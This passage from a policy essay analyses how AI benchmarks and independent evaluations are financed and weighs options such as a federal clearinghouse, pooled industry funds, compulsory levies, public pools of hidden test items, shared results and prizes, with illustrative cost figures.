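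The order in which subjects get benchmarks can also matter. In the main version of the simulation, tests of general ability, coding, safety and following instructions come first. A test of clinical reasoning arrives later, after developers have become better at reasoning than at specialist knowledge. If the evaluator keeps the clinical test private, the hidden items happen to give more credit for reasoning, so scores rise without any benefit to users. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, this problem never appeared in the runs where simple rules controlled the developers. A funder could therefore have more effect by paying for a medical benchmark early than by paying for the same benchmark later.

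However, these gaps depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers set the benchmarks' weights by hand and used judgement to infer users' needs from evidence about different professions. When they counted only users who care most about safety, 4 of the 13 benchmarks switched between having a narrower gap under private testing and a wider one. If AI had one general ability instead of six separate ones, the effect would be indistinguishable from random noise.

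The researchers also outlined, but did not run, a study of benchmark sponsorship, in which a developer helps pay for a benchmark and learns what it rewards before its rivals do. They cite OpenAI's role in FrontierMath as the real-world example. Their own funders include Good Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and NSF, all of which have supported benchmarks.

### Would researchers have chosen these subjects anyway?

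Researchers' own interests probably explain part of the pattern. A week before the deadline for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, a staff member wrote a post, *Evals projects I'd like to see*, encouraging more people to apply. The post reports many strong proposals for benchmarks of catastrophic risks, but also plenty of opportunities in the call's other two areas, evaluation methods and access for outside evaluators. The writer was most excited about access.

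All three areas were in the same call and had the same maximum grant, so the offer of money alone doesn't explain why benchmarks attracted more strong proposals. Many AI researchers know how to build a benchmark and can publish a paper about it, while work on secure access may require computer security specialists and cooperation from AI companies. But applicants had also seen what Open Philanthropy funded in 2024 and may have guessed that it wanted more of the same.

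Ease of scoring could also explain much of the pattern. Programs can check the results of many coding, mathematics and hacking tasks, and these subjects have many funders. But governments also pay for AI tests related to biological weapons, where grading can require rare expertise and secret information. Open Philanthropy said it would accept human graders and expensive tasks, so cost constrained its applicants less than it did most university groups. Ease of scoring therefore explains the choices of researchers with small budgets better than those of governments.

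Developers' product plans explain some of their spending on benchmarks. A company that sells coding tools needs coding tests whether or not a foundation wants them. Product plans can't directly explain grants from a foundation that sells nothing, but they may affect which of its benchmarks developers adopt.

Some subjects may also get more money because they matter more. A count of grants can't show whether this is the reason, since equal funding would be a poor policy if one risk were far greater than another.

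The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to follow researchers whose good proposals narrowly missed out on a grant. If most of them built their benchmarks with other money, the funder had little effect on what got measured, but if they gave up or switched to a subject the funder preferred, it had a large effect.

### Should funders focus on the most severe risks?

Coefficient Giving focuses on severe risks mainly because governments and companies increasingly plan to act on test results. Under an "if-then commitment", for example, a company promises to pause training or improve its security if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A poor test could trigger the pause too late or unnecessarily. The foundation also thinks existing tests are too easy and cover only some of the risks. Cybench, for example, doesn't directly test whether an agent can discover the most valuable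 unknown software flaws.

The British government's reason is simpler. Kyle said the main job of any government is to keep its citizens safe. It also makes sense for a state institute to specialise in threats where it can use secret information.

Critics reply that a narrow focus leaves out harms that already affect people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" about the British institute's change. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, arguing that using leading AI models for national security creates risks of its own because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models.

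Bias can also be a security problem. If police use a model to look for fraud and it wrongly flags people from one ethnic group, innocent people come under suspicion and investigators miss some of the real criminals. Testing the model's accuracy for different groups would serve both fairness and security.

The value of a test also depends on how likely it is to prevent harm, not just on how severe the harm would be. Suppose a $1 million cybersecurity test has a 0.1% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. Its expected benefit is $10 million. A $1 million test of a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits would be worth just as much if it had a 20% chance of preventing $50 million in wrong decisions. These numbers are invented, and real estimates for rare catastrophes are very uncertain. But a seventh cybersecurity benchmark may be less likely to change a decision than the first good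 benchmark in a neglected language.

A foundation or institute can reasonably specialise if someone else covers the subjects it leaves out. The known funders of mental health benchmarks are Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own chatbots are among those that need testing.

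## How could benchmarks be financed better?

A good funding model for benchmarks would raise enough money, prevent funders from influencing the findings, cover maintenance as well as launches, and widen the range of subjects tested. No current funding source does all four well.

*Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, summarises public comments on how to check AI systems. Commenters complained of too little money, computing power and skilled staff, and warned that companies can end up controlling the auditors they hire.

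Developers now have more than enough money to deal with the shortage. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about two and a half times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

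The arrangement does less well on independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would have trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

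In October, Anthropic also began giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Donors, not Anthropic, pay METR's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments. If Accenture publishes its assessments too, outsiders could compare the conclusions of an evaluator Anthropic pays with those of one it doesn't.

### The clearinghouse proposal

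The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting a federal body between developers and the auditors who check their safety claims. The scheme has four parts:

1. **Oversight.** A new clearinghouse, itself under direct government oversight, supervises AI auditing firms.
2. **Accreditation.** Firms have to meet minimum standards before they can do audits through the clearinghouse.
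3. **Fees.** Developers that opt in pay fees, which help to support the accredited firms, including new ones.
4. **Assignment.** The clearinghouse decides which firm audits which developer.

Having the clearinghouse assign audits matters most for evaluators' independence. In the earlier example of repeat contracts, a harsh report cost an evaluator $300,000 in expected fees because the developer was less likely to hire it again. If the clearinghouse assigns the next audit without asking the developer, a harsh report doesn't reduce the evaluator's expected fees.

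Some of the pressure would move to the clearinghouse, because developers join voluntarily and can leave. Suppose ten developers each pay $5 million a year and two leave after harsh audits. The clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers may start to prefer gentler auditors. Requiring developers to commit to several years of fees would reduce this risk.

Accreditation has a precedent in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes a programme for companies that test generative AI applications. The programme is meant to help businesses find competent testers in fields such as healthcare and finance. Testing a bank's chatbot is much easier than assessing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, so a US scheme would need stricter requirements for some audits.

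A federal clearinghouse could also face the same political pressure as federal agencies, even if private auditors did the technical work. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House is a recent warning. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do that work under public supervision because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise. Assigning the auditors by fixed rules or by lottery would leave officials less room to reward friendly companies or punish others.

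Audit fees wouldn't automatically pay for public benchmarks, since an auditor could build private tests and discard them after one job. The clearinghouse would have to set aside part of the fees for public tests and their repair.

### Who would opt in?

A developer would join if the benefits exceeded the fee and the risk of a bad report. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a similar scheme, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. It mentions two benefits for developers, a trusted signal and legal clarity.

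The signal would be most useful to developers that expect to do well. If customers treated staying out as a warning sign, the safest developers would join first and make the others look worse, which could persuade more of them to join. But if customers didn't notice who had stayed out, the developers with the weakest safety work could do so without losing business. Large customers, including governments, could change this by buying only from participants.

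Some developers already need an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House's voluntary pact in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They can currently choose the evaluator themselves, so the clearinghouse would have to offer enough extra credibility to make up for losing that choice.

Protection from lawsuits would probably attract more companies to audits than a seal of approval would, but companies would then want the easiest audit available. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It would be safer for courts to treat a good audit as evidence that a developer took care, without barring lawsuits.

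A flat fee would discourage small developers. A $5 million fee is 0.05% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 25% for one that sells $20 million. The clearinghouse could charge in proportion to sales, or let small developers join for free. Otherwise, its seal might partly show which companies could afford the fee.

### Could developers pool their money without the government?

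*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked on a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

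Koivula and Tlaie's precedent is the German inspection group TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into a system that now inspects products such as cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a strong reason to want good inspections, since an explosion could destroy their own property, but an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes. This is why they also call for strong liability laws.

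The companies already have a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum announced in 2023. It started with more than $10 million from developers and philanthropists, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it. The initial amount could pay for about 13 benchmarks at the earlier illustrative cost of $756,000 each, so the fund would need new contributions every year to maintain many tests.

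A pooled fund weakens each payer's influence but doesn't remove it. If five companies contribute equally and one withdraws, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator with a single customer would lose all of its income. But all five companies might oppose testing a certain risk. It would help to have researchers and public representatives choose what to test, and to publish the proposals the fund rejects.

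### Compulsory fees in medicine and accounting

Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. Review times for ordinary new drugs roughly halved over the following decade. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, though a small company can usually get it waived for its first application.

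A drug company can't choose its FDA reviewer, and it pays the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. But the industry negotiates review deadlines and other performance goals with the FDA each time the fee programme is renewed. Some researchers later found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. If developers paid for AI evaluations, they might press for speed rather than a particular result.

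The law also discourages Congress from replacing public funding with fees, because the FDA can collect fees only if that funding stays above a set level. A levy for AI evaluation would need a similar rule, or legislators could cut CAISI's budget by the amount the levy raised.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Those companies pay a compulsory fee based on their market value, and the smallest are exempt. The fee pays for inspections of auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Some studies have linked the inspections to better audits, but in 2024 inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 39% of the audits inspected. The board selects many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

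The clearinghouse proposal goes further than the accounting rules, because the developer would not choose its auditor. A different US model gives the industry more power. Brokers run FINRA under a federal agency's supervision, and it writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them. Cato Institute (2026) discusses a similar arrangement for AI, in which independent technical organisations would update the testing standards. Such a body could act faster than an agency, but developers would have more influence over the rules that apply to them.

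### What would a 0.1% levy buy?

A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would have raised $19 million. The table also shows two other possible bases for a levy. Each of the last three columns assumes that all the money is spent on one kind of purchase, at the costs given earlier.

| What the levy is charged on | Raised at 0.1% | New 300-question benchmarks ($756,000) | HAL sweeps, one attempt per task ($40,000) | HAL sweeps, eight attempts per task ($320,000) |
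|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 ($4.1 billion) | $4.1 million | 5 | 102 | 12 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 ($19 billion) | $19 million | 25 | 475 | 59 |
| OpenAI's computing commitment, 2026 ($50 billion) | $50 million | 66 | 1,250 | 156 |

A sensible budget would mix these and include repairs. Rechecking an existing 300-question benchmark would cost $168,000 if experts spent four hours on each question at $100 an hour, with 40% overhead. With $19 million, a fund could build 10 new benchmarks, run a HAL sweep with eight attempts every quarter, and recheck 60 existing benchmarks. More than half the money would go to rechecking, which existing funders seldom pay for. Newer models would make the sweeps more expensive, but even at three times the price they would take up only a fifth of the budget.

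Developers could easily afford this. For Anthropic, 0.1% of a year's spending on computing and infrastructure, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would be about $40 million. That is a fifth of what the company already expects to invest each year in the area its partnership with Accenture covers.

A company could reduce a charge on research by reclassifying some of it as product work, and a charge on capital spending by renting chips instead of buying them. Charging for all computing would prevent both but would also tax the computing that serves customers. Any of these charges would raise less in a downturn, when benchmarks still need repairs, so the fund could save a year's income while company spending is growing.

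Exempting the first $100 million of spending from the levy would protect small developers at little cost. A startup that spent $50 million would pay nothing, and OpenAI's bill for 2025 would fall by $100,000.

### Public pools of hidden questions

Esposito and Zhang want sustained public or quasi-public investment in pools of test items that stay hidden while in use. They say that publishing the items and publishing the procedures have opposite effects on a benchmark's validity.

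Their formula for an item's usefulness shows why exposure matters:

usefulness = match with the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

An item's exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how far developers have worked it out through leaks or by training for its format. At 0.5, the item loses half its usefulness, even if its difficulty is still right. Publishing how the makers chose, checked and graded the items doesn't give away the answers, and it lets outsiders look for weak methods.

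A public body could keep a pool of 1,000 items and replace 200 each year. At $2,520 an item, the pool would cost $2.52 million to build and $504,000 a year to renew. The body could publish the retired items so that outsiders could check them for mistakes, and have a few independent experts inspect the live ones in confidence. If models improved as quickly as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, replacing a fifth of the pool each year would be too slow. Replacing half would cost $1.26 million a year.

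NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, reported in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), is the closest existing example of a public pool. It uses hidden test data, but it is too new to have shown its effects. NIST's older TREC programme probably returned more than it cost, though its declining influence on web search suggests that a public pool could fall behind the industry.

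Hidden test questions are hardest to protect when the model is closed, because the evaluator usually has to send them through the developer's servers, where the developer could store them. A contract can forbid this. A public body could also retire questions after using them on a closed model, though this would raise its costs.

A public pool could widen what gets measured because it doesn't need customers. Legislators could reserve part of the money for languages and public services that commercial benchmarks neglect. They could also narrow what gets measured, as Britain's government did when it said its institute would not focus on bias.

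### Cheaper tests through shared results and computing

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, wants evaluators to stop paying to repeat each other's runs. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. They usually publish only the final score, so nobody else can reuse the detailed results.

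The coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for detailed results, software that checks submissions, and converters for popular testing tools such as Inspect. Dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection by April 2026.

Suppose four groups each plan to spend $40,000 on a similar sweep. If one group runs it in full and the other three each reuse half of its results, the total falls from $160,000 to $100,000. The savings could pay for repeated attempts or harder versions of the tasks.

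*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks, since reuse would halve the cost, while the best-known shortening method cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But evaluators can do both, and reuse doesn't require dropping any tasks.

Shared results still have to be trustworthy. A developer could submit only its best runs, so outside evaluators would need to repeat a random sample. Detailed records can also reveal the questions, which would make a hidden pool of questions useless. A public body could wait to release those records until it retires the questions, or let approved researchers study them in a secure system.

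Public computing credits help with a different cost, but free use of chips alone does little for tests of closed models. When the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models to support research on topics including safety and evaluation. One million dollars would pay for 25 HAL sweeps, but the credits covered only OpenAI's models.

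If a public programme decides who gets such credits, evaluators don't have to stay on good terms with the developer to receive them. A government could go further and buy model use in bulk for any qualified evaluator, including those who plan to criticise the seller. Credits cover only model use, so another funder would still have to pay the people who write and repair the questions.

### Prizes and promises to buy

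A prize attracts people the funder doesn't know, and the funder pays only for finished work. With money from Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 in prizes for safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition. It awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

One of the top prizes went to Cybench, a benchmark from Stanford, which had already received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy for cybersecurity benchmarks. The $50,000 prize recognised a good project but could not have paid for work on that scale. Prizes also favour groups that can afford to work without knowing whether they will be paid. A funder could hold back half of each award until the benchmark's makers had maintained it for two years.

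With an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises that if a product that doesn't exist yet is developed and meets a standard, the funder will buy it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The vaccines reached more than 150 million children over the next decade. But companies already had suitable vaccines close to market, so the programme is better evidence that such promises increase supply than that they lead to inventions.

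The method could suit benchmarks in neglected languages. A foundation might promise $3,000 for each of 1,000 medical questions in Hindi that pass an independent check, up to $3 million in total. At the earlier cost of $2,520 per usable question, a producer would make $480 on each. If only a quarter of the candidate questions passed instead of half, each usable question would cost $5,040 and the producer would lose $2,040 on it. The funder would have to set the price well and pay a yearly fee for repairs after the first purchase.

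### What would Congress fund?

Of the bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, those for the US testing centre and the National AI Research Resource would support evaluation most directly. Both still have to pass the full House and the Senate. The $20 million a year proposed for the centre is about what a 0.1% levy on OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending would raise.

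The committee also approved smaller NIST programmes for tracking AI flaws and documenting AI models, according to Roll Call. These could help evaluators learn which faults to test for. But the bills' sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the centre and the computing programme with limits on state AI laws. This could help the funding pass, but could also make it depend on agreement over those limits, which are much more contentious.

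### Comparing the options

| Option | Raises enough money? | Keeps payers away from findings? | Pays for maintenance? | Widens what is measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse with opt-in fees | If most large developers join | Mostly, though they can leave | Only if it reserves fees for shared tests | If its standards cover neglected risks |
| Pooled industry fund | Yes, while companies keep paying | Partly | Possible with yearly contributions | Limited if companies choose the subjects |
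| Compulsory levy | Yes, even at 0.1% | Yes, if an independent body spends it | Yes, if the law reserves a share | Yes, under the same condition |
| Public pool of hidden items | If legislators keep funding it | Yes, but politicians may interfere | Yes, by replacing items each year | Yes, if its managers have that task |
| Shared results | No, but existing money goes further | No change | Indirectly, through savings | Little |
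| Public computing credits | For runs, but not for experts | Yes, if developers don't choose recipients | Little | Somewhat, by admitting poorer groups |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | For chosen projects | Usually, with independent judges | Only with later payments | Yes, for subjects the funder names |

A levy could pay for a public pool, and shared results could lower the pool's running costs. This combination does well on all four tests, but it needs a competent body to spend the money. It would also take longer to set up than a voluntary fund, which companies could start without waiting for a law.

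More funding could still pay for bad tests. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. An employer can pay for a required audit that doesn't show whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

Accreditation alone wouldn't prevent this, since a qualified auditor can use a poor benchmark. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A fund could therefore pay for a new benchmark in stages, starting with a small trial. Experts who didn't help make the benchmark would check the trial items, and the fund would release the rest of the money only if the items passed. Spending $75,600 on the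 trial, a tenth of the illustrative benchmark's cost, would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-nine chance of stopping the fund from wasting the other $680,400.
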